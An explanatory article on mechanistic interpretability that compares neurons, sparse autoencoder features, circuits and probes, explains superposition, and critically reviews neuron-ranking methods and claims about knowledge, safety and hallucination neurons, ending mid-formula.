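# Neurons, sparse autoencoder features, circuits and probes: how interpretability methods choose the units that explain a neural network, and how far their findings can be trusted

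## What are the units that interpretability methods look for?

Interpretability is the study of how a neural network computes its output. A network's behaviour depends on millions or billions of numerical weights. Training sets those weights, so no programmer decides which of them will handle grammar and which will help recall the capital of Texas. Researchers who want to explain a behaviour have to find the responsible parts themselves, but first they have to decide what counts as a part. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) review the usual candidates, including single neurons, learned features and circuits. They argue that researchers should treat the choice as a hypothesis to test, because it is easy to assume that a behaviour is organised at whatever level one's method happened to give promising results.

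### Inside a transformer

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind ChatGPT, Claude and nearly all other current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. It starts by turning each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In BERT-base, a small early model, the list has 768 entries. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds its output to it. The running sum is called the *residual stream*. An *activation* is the number, or vector of numbers, that some part of the network produces on a given input.

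Each layer has two components. *Attention* moves information between positions in the text: several attention heads work in parallel, and each one weights the positions it can look at and copies over a mix of what it finds there. This is how the position just before a verb can receive the information that the subject, several words back, was plural. The *MLP block* (also called the feedforward block) then works on each position separately. If we leave out a normalisation step, the survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Understanding AI from the Inside*, gives the layer as

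$$h' = h + \text{Attn}(h), \qquad h_{\text{next}} = h' + \text{MLP}(h'),$$

$$\text{MLP}(h') = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h' + b_1) + b_2.$$

The matrix $W_1$ expands the vector to many more coordinates than the residual stream has, the nonlinear function $\sigma$ acts on each coordinate separately, and $W_2$ projects the result back down. In the original transformer, $\sigma$ was the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Newer models such as Llama 3 use a gated version, which computes two expansions and multiplies them coordinate by coordinate, so the inner values can also be negative.

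After the last layer, one more matrix turns the residual stream into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Since every component only adds to the stream, researchers can split a token's logit into a direct contribution from each component.

### Four candidate units

An *MLP neuron* is one coordinate inside the MLP block, after the nonlinearity and before $W_2$. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes each neuron as a pair of vectors. One detects a pattern in the residual stream, and the neuron adds the other to the stream in proportion to its activation. Neurons are already part of the network, so finding them requires no labels, though interpreting them may. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of method. The first starts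 with a neuron and collects the texts that activate it most, which a person usually has to look at. The second starts with a *concept*, which is any property that people can label in the input or output, such as past tense, and ranks the neurons. Most methods of the second kind need texts with the concept already marked.

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small additional network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a few active entries of a large dictionary. Each entry, called an *SAE feature*, has a direction and, on each input, an activation that sets how much of that direction to add. Training uses unlabelled activations, so researchers don't have to name concepts in advance, but they must work out afterwards what each feature means. The dictionary entries may not match anything the model itself uses, so Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*,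 prefer the neutral word "latents".

A *circuit* is a subset of the network's parts and connections that researchers say carries out a given task. Its nodes can be attention heads, whole MLP blocks, neurons or SAE features, so researchers must choose a smaller unit before they look for a circuit. The search requires a task, given as one or more prompts, and a number to explain, but not a concept label for each node. For example, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses sentence openings such as "The parents" and measures how much higher the model scores "are" than "is". Some circuits describe the model's responses to a whole dataset of such prompts, while others describe its response to a single prompt.

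A *probe* is a simple classifier, usually linear, that learns to predict a concept from a network's activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. The weights form a vector, which is called the probe's direction. Probing requires examples labelled for the chosen concept, so it can only find concepts that somebody thought to label.

### Two things called a neuron

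Ferrando and colleagues use "neuron" only for the outputs of a nonlinearity applied to each coordinate separately. Sajjad and colleagues use it for any single dimension of any component's output. By their definition, BERT-base has 768 neurons in each layer's output and 64 in each attention head's. *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018), an early study of translation and language models, also uses the broader sense. Two names avoid the confusion: *MLP neuron* for the narrow sense, and *hidden dimension* for a coordinate of any other internal vector, such as the residual stream.

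The nonlinearity gives us a reason to treat some coordinates as more meaningful than others. Suppose a network only multiplied its input by one matrix and then another. We could rotate the vector between the two multiplications by any angle, build the opposite rotation into the second matrix, and get the same output on every input. The vector's coordinates would change but the network's function would not, so the function gives us no basis for choosing one set of coordinates as the meaningful ones.

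When a nonlinearity acts on each coordinate separately, the result depends on the choice of axes. For example, ReLU turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). But if we first rotate the vector by 45 degrees, we get (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls such a set of axes a *privileged basis*. A privileged basis favors lining concepts up with individual neurons during training but does not guarantee it, and the paper notes that neurons that each match a single concept seem rare in large language models.

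The residual stream should have no privileged basis, because components read from it and write to it through matrices that could absorb any rotation, but in practice this is only roughly true. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) found that 20 to 60 of the 1,280 hidden dimensions in a typical layer of a 200-million-parameter model sometimes took extreme values. If the axes were arbitrary, large values should be spread over many coordinates. When they trained models with random rotations between the stream and the layers, the extreme values disappeared from the stream and the models performed just as well. The outliers therefore look like a side effect of training, and the main suspected cause is the Adam optimiser, which rescales the update to each weight separately. An individual hidden dimension can stand out, but there is much less reason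 to expect it to be meaningful than an MLP neuron.

Papers that seem to disagree about neurons often use the word for different values in the network. According to Arora and colleagues, earlier comparisons with SAE features treated the coordinates of the MLP's *output*, after $W_2$, as the neurons. In Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, they found that circuits for subject–verb agreement were about 100 times smaller when they used the values before $W_2$ instead. A poor result for the output coordinates is therefore weak evidence about the neurons before $W_2$.

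### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Even MLP neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts. Units that do this are called *polysemantic*, while units that respond to a single concept are called *monosemantic*. For example, Arora and colleagues list automatically generated descriptions for neuron 725 in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, which connect its positive activations with chemical production processes and its negative ones with French words such as "pourrait" and "va".

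The leading explanation is *superposition*, the hypothesis that networks store more concepts than they have dimensions, as overlapping directions that are rarely active together. A small example shows how this can work. Say a model has to keep track of three concepts (French text, program code and recipes) in a vector with two coordinates. Two dimensions only have room for two perpendicular directions, so with three there must be some overlap. Shi and colleagues work through the most even arrangement, with three vectors of length 1 at 120 degrees to each other:

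$$\text{French} = (1,\ 0), \quad \text{code} = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \quad \text{recipe} = (-0.5,\ -0.87).$$

When a concept is present at strength 1, the model adds its vector. A probe for code takes the dot product of the resulting vector with the code direction. The last column below shows this value after a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero.

| Concepts present | First coordinate | Second coordinate | Probe along code | Probe after threshold |
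|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| code | −0.5 | 0.87 | 1 | 1 |
| recipe | −0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5 | 0 |
| French and code | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| all three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first coordinate changes for all three concepts, and the second goes up for code and down for recipes, so someone inspecting coordinates one at a time would call both polysemantic. The probe does better, since its reading is highest for code, but it also reads −0.5 when only one of the other concepts is present. This unwanted reading is called *interference*. When only one concept is present, at any strength, the threshold removes the interference completely. When French and code are both present, the probe registers code at half strength. When all three are present, as in the source code of a French recipe site, the vectors cancel and the result is the same as for a text with none of them, so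 no decoder can tell the two cases apart.

This kind of storage is only worthwhile if the concepts are sparse, meaning rarely present. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues trained toy models to compress five features into two dimensions and recover them through a ReLU. When the features were present most of the time, the network stored the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five in a pentagon. Vectors with more dimensions have room for far more features, because the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

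The threshold strongly affects how well a readout can recover a concept. Shi and colleagues consider two independent concepts stored in a single dimension, one pointing up and the other down. They calculate that the best linear readout explains exactly half of the variance of each concept, however rare the concepts are. A readout with a ReLU explains about 99% if each concept is present 1% of the time. A linear probe can therefore score poorly on a concept that the network does store.

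It is uncertain how much superposition occurs in large language models, and Barez and colleagues still class it there as a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons don't prove it, because they can arise in other ways. If a network stores two concepts along perpendicular directions that are each 45 degrees from the neuron axes, each neuron will respond to both concepts even though the directions don't overlap. Shi and colleagues also cite work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) in which random initialisation left several concepts on one neuron, even though the networks had enough neurons to give each concept its own. Some apparent polysemanticity may also come from spelling. A neuron that fires for both a financial bank and a river bank may be tracking the word form "bank" before the model has distinguished the two meanings. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) attributes most of the neurons shared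 between two senses of a word to this effect and only a small remainder to superposition.

### Correlation and intervention

If a unit is active on French text and quiet otherwise, that is correlational evidence, as is a probe that predicts French accurately. Such evidence shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Shi and colleagues point out that a linear probe can read many properties of the input even from networks with random, untrained weights.

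To gather evidence by intervention, researchers change the unit and observe the output. *Ablation* replaces the unit's activation with zero, its average or another fixed value. The average is often safer than zero, which the unit may never normally take. If the model then no longer prefers "are" to "is" after "The parents", the unit was contributing to that preference. *Activation patching* replaces the activation with its value on a different input. For example, researchers can record the unit's activation on "The parent" and insert it during a run on "The parents". A shift towards "is" suggests that the unit carries information about grammatical number. *Steering* changes activations along a chosen unit or direction to alter the output, for instance by doubling a neuron's activation or adding a multiple of a probe's direction to the residual stream.

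Finding what a neuron responds to may not show how much the model relies on that neuron. In experiments by Gurnee and colleagues (2023), which Shi and colleagues review, individual neurons detected French text. Ablating one such neuron raised the loss, a measure of prediction error, by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters but by only 0.2% in a model with 6.9 billion, presumably because the larger model had other ways to handle French.

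Interventions can also mislead. Hu and colleagues note that when researchers ablate attention heads, later components partly compensate, and by different amounts on different inputs. A unit may therefore contribute to the model's output even if ablating it has little effect. A large effect shows that the unit matters, but not what it computes. With these limits in mind, Shi and colleagues grade claims about a feature on six levels. A successful probe supports only the lowest two, which concern whether information is present and readable. Ablation or steering can support the fifth, that the model uses the feature in the claimed way. To reach the sixth, an explanation must predict the results of interventions that weren't used to construct it.

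### AUROC and Jaccard overlap

*AUROC* measures how well a unit or probe separates inputs with a concept from inputs without it. It is the chance that a random input with the concept gets a higher score than a random input without it. Say a neuron has activations of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 on three French sentences, and 0.5 and 0.1 on two English ones. Of the six possible French-English pairs, the French sentence has the higher activation in five (the exception is 0.2 against 0.5), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A perfect classifier gets 1 and random guessing gets 0.5. AUROC doesn't require choosing a cutoff for what counts as "active".

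*Jaccard overlap*, or intersection over union, is the number of members two sets share divided by the number that belong to at least one of them. Sajjad and colleagues describe its use for matching neurons to concepts. With a cutoff of 0.4, the neuron above is active on two of the French sentences and one English one. Two sentences are therefore in both the active set and the French set, and four are in at least one, so the overlap is 0.5. Lowering the cutoff to 0.15 adds the third French sentence to the active set and raises the overlap to 0.75, even though the neuron is unchanged.

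The same measure can compare two selections of units. If two methods each pick ten neurons and agree on five, the overlap is 5/15, or 0.33, even though half of each list is the same. The chance level is also much lower than AUROC's 0.5. Two random picks of ten neurons out of a thousand have an expected overlap of about 0.005.

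## How are neurons selected for a concept, and do the selection methods agree?

To find the neurons for a concept such as past tense, researchers record activations on labelled words, score every neuron and keep the highest-scoring ones. They select neurons this way because they can't test every combination. There are about 2 × 10²² ways to pick ten neurons out of 768. The many possible scoring methods make different assumptions about how a network stores a concept.

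### The ranking formulas

Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, compare six methods. Two of these score each neuron by itself. Let $z_n(w)$ be the activation of neuron $n$ on word $w$, and let $C$ be the set of words that have the concept. *Probeless* takes the neuron's average activation on the concept words and subtracts its average on the other words:

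$$R(n) = \operatorname*{mean}_{w \in C} z_n(w) \;-\; \operatorname*{mean}_{w \notin C} z_n(w).$$

Antverg and Belinkov (2021) introduced the method in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*. Their version uses the absolute difference. For attributes with more than two values, such as first, second and third person, it sums the absolute differences over all pairs of values.

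The *intersection over union* method (IoU) scores a neuron by its Jaccard overlap with the concept, with the cutoff $\delta$ at some percentile of the neuron's activations:

$$R(n) = \frac{|A_n \cap C|}{|A_n \cup C|}, \qquad A_n = \{w : z_n(w) > \delta\}.$$

Three more methods train a linear classifier on all the neurons at once and rank them by the absolute size of their weights, $R(n) = |\theta_n|$. The classifier minimises

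$$-\sum_w \log P_\theta(c_w \mid z(w)) \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_n |\theta_n| \;+\; \lambda_2 \sum_n \theta_n^2,$$

where $c_w$ is the correct label for word $w$. The first term is the prediction error and the other two penalise large weights. The L1 method (lasso) uses only the $\lambda_1$ penalty, the L2 method (ridge) uses only the $\lambda_2$ penalty, and the elastic net uses both.

Suppose that two neurons are exact copies and the classifier needs a total weight of 1 on them. The L1 penalty is $\lambda_1$ whether one neuron gets all the weight or each gets 0.5. The L2 penalty is $\lambda_2$ if one neuron gets all the weight, but half that if each gets 0.5. L2 therefore spreads weight over groups of correlated neurons. L1 tends to keep whichever near-copy predicts slightly better on the sample and set the rest to zero, which makes its selections unstable. Weights also depend on scale, since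 a neuron with small activations needs a large weight to have the same effect. Sajjad and colleagues therefore recommend standardising the activations first.

The last method fits a multivariate normal distribution to the activations for each label. The fit for any subset of neurons follows directly from the full fit, so researchers can score subsets without training again. A greedy search then picks the single best neuron, then the neuron that improves predictions most when added to it, and so on. If $F$ is the set chosen so far, the next neuron is

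$$\arg\max_{n \notin F}\; P(C \mid F \cup \{n\}).$$

The greedy search can miss two neurons that help only when used together. The method also works badly when activations aren't normally distributed, which is common.

### Two methods, two answers

This invented example uses four neurons, six words and the concept of past tense. For IoU, each neuron's cutoff is its median activation, so it counts as active on the three words that activate it most.

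| Neuron | walked | sang | went | walks | sings | goes | Difference of means | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 2.33 | 0.20 |
| B | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| C | 5.0 | 5.2 | 4.8 | 5.1 | 4.9 | 4.7 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| D | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 1.9 | −1.90 | 0.00 |

Probeless ranks neuron A first, while IoU ranks neuron B first. Neuron A's score comes from one word, and the neuron may be a detector for the ending "-ed". Neuron B separates the two groups perfectly, but its activations are small, so its difference of means is small.

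Neuron D is quiet on exactly the past-tense words. A classifier could use it as easily as neuron B by giving it a negative weight, yet IoU and the signed difference both rank it last. The absolute difference ranks it second. IoU instead ranks neuron C second, though C barely distinguishes the groups. That ranking doesn't mean much with so few words, because a neuron that ignored tense would get an IoU of 0.37 on average.

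### Separating the ranking from the classifier

Researchers often evaluate a ranking of neurons by training a classifier on only the top $k$ and reporting its accuracy. Antverg and Belinkov noticed that researchers usually use the same type of classifier to produce the ranking, so high accuracy could come from a good ranking or from a good classifier.

To separate the two, they tested each of seven rankings with both a linear and a Gaussian classifier. The rankings were Probeless, a ranking based on a linear classifier's weights, the greedy Gaussian ranking, the reverse of each, and a random order. They tested 156 combinations of language, grammatical attribute and layer, mainly in multilingual BERT. In this study, as in Fan and colleagues' work, "neurons" are the hidden dimensions of a layer's output, 768 per layer.

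In almost half of the cases, both classifiers did better with the proper rankings than with the random order, and better with the random order than with the reversed rankings, as one would hope. In the other cases, the choice of classifier could matter more than the choice of dimensions. Sometimes the Gaussian classifier did better with the *worst* dimensions first than the linear classifier did with its own best ones. Sometimes it was the other way round, because the Gaussian classifier modelled the activations poorly. Control tasks with random labels also suggested that the Gaussian classifier was partly memorising words.

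To compare rankings fairly, the classifier must stay the same. On small sets of dimensions, the linear classifier did better with the Gaussian ranking than with its own, and its own ranking became the better one only as the sets grew. A likely reason is that a weight in the full classifier reflects what a dimension adds to the other 767, which may be quite different from what it adds to a set of ten.

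Antverg and Belinkov also tested whether the model uses the selected dimensions, by shifting the top-ranked ones towards a different value of the attribute. They counted how often the model then predicted the right word in a different form, such as "made" for "makes". For Spanish number in layer 12, this happened in 40% of predictions with the top 80 dimensions from Probeless, 23% with 150 from the linear ranking, and 16% with 140 from the Gaussian ranking. Probeless usually did worse than the other two at classification but did best in most of these interventions. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that the information a classifier can read overlaps with the information the model uses but is not the same.

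I'd expect this particular test to favour Probeless, however.

The shift moves each dimension by a multiple of the difference between its class means, and Probeless ranks dimensions by the size of that same difference. Probeless therefore produces the largest edit for a given number of dimensions, which may explain part of its advantage.

### How far do six methods agree?

Fan and colleagues first checked how well classifier accuracy distinguishes a good selection from a random one. The classifier had to tell whether a word has a given part of speech. Half the examples were positive, so guessing would score 0.5. The accuracies below are averages over all layers of BERT. The last two columns average over the top 10, 30 and 50 dimensions in layers 1, 6 and 12.

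| Method | Accuracy with 30 dimensions | Accuracy with 100 dimensions | Average overlap | NeuronVote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probeless | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.269 | 0.532 |
| IoU | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.156 | 0.365 |
| L1 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.240 | 0.473 |
| L2 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.177 | 0.362 |
| Elastic net | – | – | 0.258 | 0.514 |
| Gaussian | – | – | 0.086 | 0.169 |
| Random | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.021 | 0.021 |

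Thirty random dimensions give an accuracy of 0.81, compared with 0.91 to 0.95 for selected ones. A hundred random dimensions do as well as the thirty that Probeless selects. The two rankings that come from linear classifiers also score highest when the linear classifier is used to evaluate them.

Since nobody knows the correct list of neurons for a concept, Fan and colleagues scored selection methods by voting. *Average overlap* is the mean Jaccard overlap between one method's top list and the lists of the other methods. *NeuronVote* also accounts for order. Each method gives more points to neurons nearer the top of its list (a Borda count), and the points determine a combined list. A method's score is its Jaccard overlap with that combined list.

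The comparison covered BERT, RoBERTa and XLM-R, with concepts from parts of speech, phrase structure and word meaning. Probeless usually scored highest, though the elastic net was slightly ahead in BERT's first layer (0.501 against 0.497 on NeuronVote for parts of speech). The other methods ranked differently in the last layers. In layer 12 of XLM-R, L2 scored 0.455 and L1 only 0.267, perhaps because the dimensions there are highly correlated.

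The paper's abstract reports that the methods share over 60% of their top neurons, but that figure describes the best pairs. Probeless and the elastic net shared up to 66%, and the elastic net and L1 up to 64%. Probeless and IoU shared at most 30%, L2 shared at most 29% with any other method, and the Gaussian method shared few neurons with any of the others. The best average overlap is only 0.27, partly because it is measured differently. The paper defines the pairwise figure as a plain intersection, while average overlap divides the intersection by the union. Two equally long lists that share 66% of their members have a Jaccard overlap of 0.66 / (2 − 0.66), or 0.49.

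The six overlap scores in the table average about 0.20, which corresponds to sharing roughly a third of each list. This is ten times the chance level, but two teams who study the same concept in the same layer with different methods should still expect to report mostly different neurons.

### How many neurons does a concept need?

Different lists of neurons could be equally good if many neurons carry the same information. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) studied how widely networks spread a concept by using *k-sparse probes*, linear classifiers that use at most $k$ neurons. If a probe is still accurate at $k = 1$, a single neuron is enough to predict the concept.

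They studied MLP neurons in seven Pythia language models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using more than 100 concepts. They first kept the neurons with the largest differences of means. They then trained a probe on these, dropped the neurons with the smallest weights and trained again, repeating this from $k$ = 256 down to 1. For small $k$ they could also run a slower algorithm that finds the provably best subset of the remaining candidates. They scored the probes by F1, which combines *precision* (the share of a probe's detections that are correct) with *recall* (the share of real cases it detects).

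The number of neurons varied enormously by concept:

- **Language and type of text.** Single neurons could identify French, Go code or US patent documents, mostly in the middle layers. One neuron was active on the word "return" only when it appeared in Go code.
- **Compound words.** In early layers, many single neurons could distinguish "social security" from phrases with only one of the two words. On a wider range of text, however, these neurons also responded to many unrelated phrases. Adding up three of them separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else the researchers tested.
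- **False statements.** Sparse probes did poorly, and accuracy kept rising until about 1,024 neurons, where it reached 90%. The researchers suspect that even this probe detected surprise at an unexpected word rather than falsehood.

This is the clearest evidence of the three for superposition in real language models, because each compound-word neuron is polysemantic, but together the neurons detect a compound word precisely. Weight statistics also suggested more superposition in the first quarter of the layers. The context neurons looked monosemantic, but Gurnee and colleagues stress that this is very hard to prove, because a neuron may also respond to something too rare to appear in a sample.

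A neuron can detect a concept with a high F1 score and still respond mostly to something else. One neuron detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest were section headings, which were too rare among the negative examples to lower the score. Needing several neurons to detect a concept also doesn't prove superposition. A probe for living female footballers might need three neurons because the model has separate neurons for being alive, being female and football.

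Larger models used fewer neurons per concept on average, but the number used for parts of speech hardly changed with model size. Some concepts may even need more neurons in a larger model. For example, a larger model may replace a general neuron for capital letters with separate ones for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting.

The most relevant result on whether selection methods agree is that many neurons can be redundant for the same concept. When the researchers tested neurons one at a time on compound words, the best few stood out, but all of the top 50 in a layer still had high F1 scores. A sparse probe that already includes a good neuron doesn't need the other 49, but another method could select several of them without being wrong.

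### Does agreement show that a selection is correct?

Fan and colleagues assume that neurons found by several methods are more informative. This is partly justified because a neuron picked by formulas with different assumptions is unlikely to be a quirk of one formula. But they acknowledge that a group of similar methods, which they call a "lobby", can outvote the rest, and that a new method could score badly because it finds a different but valid set. In their comparison, three of the six methods are the same classifier with different penalties.

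A more basic problem is that all six methods use the same activations and labels. If the past-tense words in a dataset were also rarer than the other words, every method might agree on neurons that track word frequency rather than tense.

Agreement between datasets would help to rule this out. Antverg and Belinkov found that Probeless selections for grammatical number in Spanish and French shared 70 of their top 100 dimensions, compared with 13 expected by chance. The model may represent number similarly in both languages. The overlap could also be partly due to some hidden dimensions having extreme values, since a raw difference of means gives higher ranks to dimensions with large activations in any language.

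Changing the selected units and observing the effect is a direct check. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth and colleagues, 2026) does this for rows of weight matrices, each of which produces one coordinate of an attention or MLP component. Two of the paper's rankings use attribution. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backwards through the network, dividing the output score among the units of each layer. Integrated gradients (IG) adds up gradients along a path from a baseline input to the real one. A consensus ranking combines the two with a Borda count.

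They set the 30% of rows that each method ranked least important to zero and measured perplexity, a measure of prediction error. This should do little damage if the ranking is good. In Llama 3.1 8B, perplexity was 830 with LRP, 98 with IG and 66 with the consensus. Combining LRP with *shuffled* IG ranks also lowered it to 119, so much of the improvement over LRP did not depend on the two methods agreeing. Zeroing only the rows that both methods put in their bottom 30% gave the lowest perplexity, 10.7, but that list is necessarily shorter, so part of the benefit may come from zeroing fewer rows.

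The consensus was less useful for finding the most important rows. Removing rows that LRP but not IG ranked highly caused more damage than removing the consensus choices (a perplexity of 3.3 million against 1.5 million). The methods can therefore disagree about units that are important. A consistent ranking can also be wrong. Ranking rows by average activation gave nearly the same order with 8 text samples as with 128, but removing the rows it ranked as unimportant raised perplexity to about 140,000.

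Eswar and colleagues then looked for rows whose removal makes a model refuse harmful requests. The top 1% of rows according to LRP and IG had a Jaccard overlap of only 3 to 6%, yet removing either set increased refusals. In Llama 3.1 8B, refusal of hateful requests rose from 49% to over 80%, while removing random rows from the same layers, matched in number to LRP's, lowered it to 27% on average. Neither set can therefore be called the only set of neurons responsible, though the low overlap does not show that either selection is wrong.

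### Has practice improved?

Some papers from 2026 use several rankings and test the result by intervention, but others still rely on a single score. *FearCaut-Qwen* (Zhou, 2026) combines four rankings to find MLP neurons related to fear in a model that processes images and text. The first divides the difference of means by the standard deviation, which would reverse the order of the first two neurons in the invented example, with 9.0 for neuron B and 0.7 for neuron A. The others measure how far a neuron's average activation on fearful images differs from its overall average, how often it is among the most active 1% of its layer, and how much information its activation provides about the emotion.

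The four rankings barely agreed, with pairwise overlaps between 0.000 and 0.030. An overlap of 0.03 between two lists of 256 neurons means they share about 15. The Borda consensus is therefore a compromise between different definitions of a fear neuron, and doesn't show that the four methods confirm each other. The consensus was more reproducible than the disagreement between rankings might suggest. Lists from resampled images had an average overlap of 0.59 with the original, although lists from separate folds of the data reached only 0.20.

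Zhou also set the 256 selected neurons to zero. The model's recall for fear fell by 0.129 and its recall for the other categories hardly changed, while zeroing matched sets of random neurons had almost no effect. This is better evidence than the vote, but the test set had only 70 fearful images, so the drop amounts to about nine images.

A less demanding precaution is to repeat the selection with a second score. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) ranks language-specific neurons by gradient times activation and also by the difference in activation between languages. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026), a study of protein models, uses only AUROC to match neurons to concepts, but compares each neuron's best score with the best it gets on randomised concepts. The comparison matters because the highest of many scores will look impressive even if all are due to chance.

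The circularity that Antverg and Belinkov described persists. Knauer and Rodner (2026), in *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, searched a model for tabular medical data for neurons that respond to a single diagnostic code. They scored each neuron on how strongly it is associated with a code compared with other neurons, and on how exclusive that association is. The exclusivity score never exceeded 0.73 out of 1, and the best neuron was statistically significant in two of four tasks. Their search outperformed sparse probes, but the comparison used the same two scores that the search was designed to maximise.

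*Psychological Concept Neurons* (Harada and Hamada, 2026) ranks neurons for five personality traits by average precision alone, using 60 questionnaire statements. With so few statements and hundreds of thousands of MLP neurons, some neurons will separate the traits well by chance. The interventions change the top 30% of neurons in a layer or in the whole model, so even a successful intervention is weak evidence that the ranking found the right individual neurons.

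## Are the neurons said to control a behaviour found again when the selection is repeated?

Since 2021, several papers have claimed that a small share of a model's MLP neurons is responsible for a behaviour, such as recalling a fact, refusing a harmful request or making up an answer. This is a stronger claim than that some neurons predict a concept, because the neurons must also affect the behaviour. It must also be these neurons in particular, so a second search with new data or a new random seed should find mostly the same ones. Most of the papers tested whether the neurons predict and affect the behaviour, but few checked whether a second search would find the same neurons.

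### Knowledge neurons

In the first study of the series, *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) looked for neurons linked to facts. They gave BERT prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is ___" and scored each MLP neuron with integrated gradients. This meant raising the neuron's activation from zero to its normal value in 20 steps and adding up how strongly the probability of "Dublin" responded. For each prompt, they kept the neurons that scored above 20% of the maximum. They then kept only the neurons that came up for most rewordings of the same fact, hoping to remove those that respond to grammar or to particular words.

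This left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, out of 36,864. The number is small partly because the researchers adjusted the required share of rewordings until the average fell between two and five. Setting the chosen neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Making the same changes to neurons chosen only for high activation had almost no effect.

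A model can retain a fact even when the probability of the correct answer falls. If it gives "Dublin" a probability of 0.9, a 29% reduction leaves 0.64, and "Dublin" is still its answer. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, examined how often the answer changes. They applied the same search to grammar and found one neuron in BERT for singular determiners ("this", "that") and another for plural ones ("these", "those"). Suppressing the neurons shifted the probabilities in the expected direction but changed at most 5.2% of the model's choices between the correct and incorrect forms. For facts, the paper cites tests by Yao and colleagues (2023), in which editing knowledge neurons produced the intended new answer in only 1.7% to 47.9% of cases, depending on the model and dataset.

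The plural neuron's effects also didn't follow the rules of grammar. Suppressing it made "scattered" less likely, although "scattered rioting" is grammatical. "Scattered" occurs more often with plural nouns. Niu and colleagues conclude that such neurons store patterns of which words occur together, and that the final output depends on the rest of the model. The neurons may still help the model recall a fact, but these results are little evidence that they store it.

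The grammar experiment is also an early test of whether repeated searches find the same neurons, since it included a separate search for each of 283 determiner-noun pairs. The plural neuron came up in every search with "these" or "those", and the singular one in 93% of searches with "this" and 75% with "that". A search can therefore return the same neuron nearly every time even though that neuron rarely determines the output.

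### Skill neurons and safety neurons

Two further claims from before 2025 are based on very different selection rules. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models*, looked for neurons in RoBERTa that could each perform a classification task alone. They first trained soft prompts, a few extra input vectors that adapt the model to the task while its weights stay fixed. They then treated each neuron as a classifier that gives one label when its activation on a soft prompt is above average and the other when it is below. A neuron's score is its accuracy, with the labels swapped if that works better, averaged over five training runs.

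Each neuron's score is an average over five runs, so the ranking favours neurons that predict well in all of them. On two sentiment tasks, the best single neuron was correct about 92% of the time, as good as the full model with its soft prompts. On one of the seven tasks, however, the best neurons reached only 56%, against 70% for the full model. Adding noise to the top-ranked neurons reduced accuracy much more than adding it to random ones.

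*Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared three models of about 7 billion parameters before and after safety training. It ranked neurons by how much their activations on the same text typically differed between the two versions (the root mean square difference). Copying the activations of the top 20,000 neurons from the safety-trained version into the earlier one recovered over 90% of the safety-trained version's performance. Copying those of random neurons from the same layers had no effect. The chosen neurons make up 3 to 6% of each model's neurons, many more than the handful in the work on facts.

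Chen and colleagues also repeated the training with five random seeds, and the lists of selected neurons overlapped by more than 95%. One reason is that they score each neuron separately, so two similar neurons can both be selected. Another may be that their training only multiplies each activation by a learned factor, so neurons with large activations tend to show large changes in every run, whatever their function. The five runs also used the same data, so the overlap doesn't show that different safety data would select the same neurons.

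Even a reproducible list may not be specific to the behaviour it is named after. About 15,000 neurons appeared on both the safety list and a helpfulness list made in the same way. When the researchers copied these neurons' activations from a model trained for helpfulness into one trained for safety, the second model became more helpful and less safe.

The term "safety neuron" has no single definition either. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) uses it for MLP neurons whose contribution to the residual stream points strongly along a "refusal direction". A neuron could meet this definition even if safety training hardly changed its activation.

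### Hallucination neurons

The most discussed recent claim concerns hallucination, which is when a model gives a plausible but false answer. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, asked models general-knowledge questions from a dataset called TriviaQA, ten times each. They kept 1,000 questions that the model always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always got wrong. For each MLP neuron $j$, they measured the size of its contribution relative to the whole block's output:

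$$\text{CETT}_j = \frac{\lVert a_j w_j \rVert}{\lVert \sum_k a_k w_k \rVert},$$

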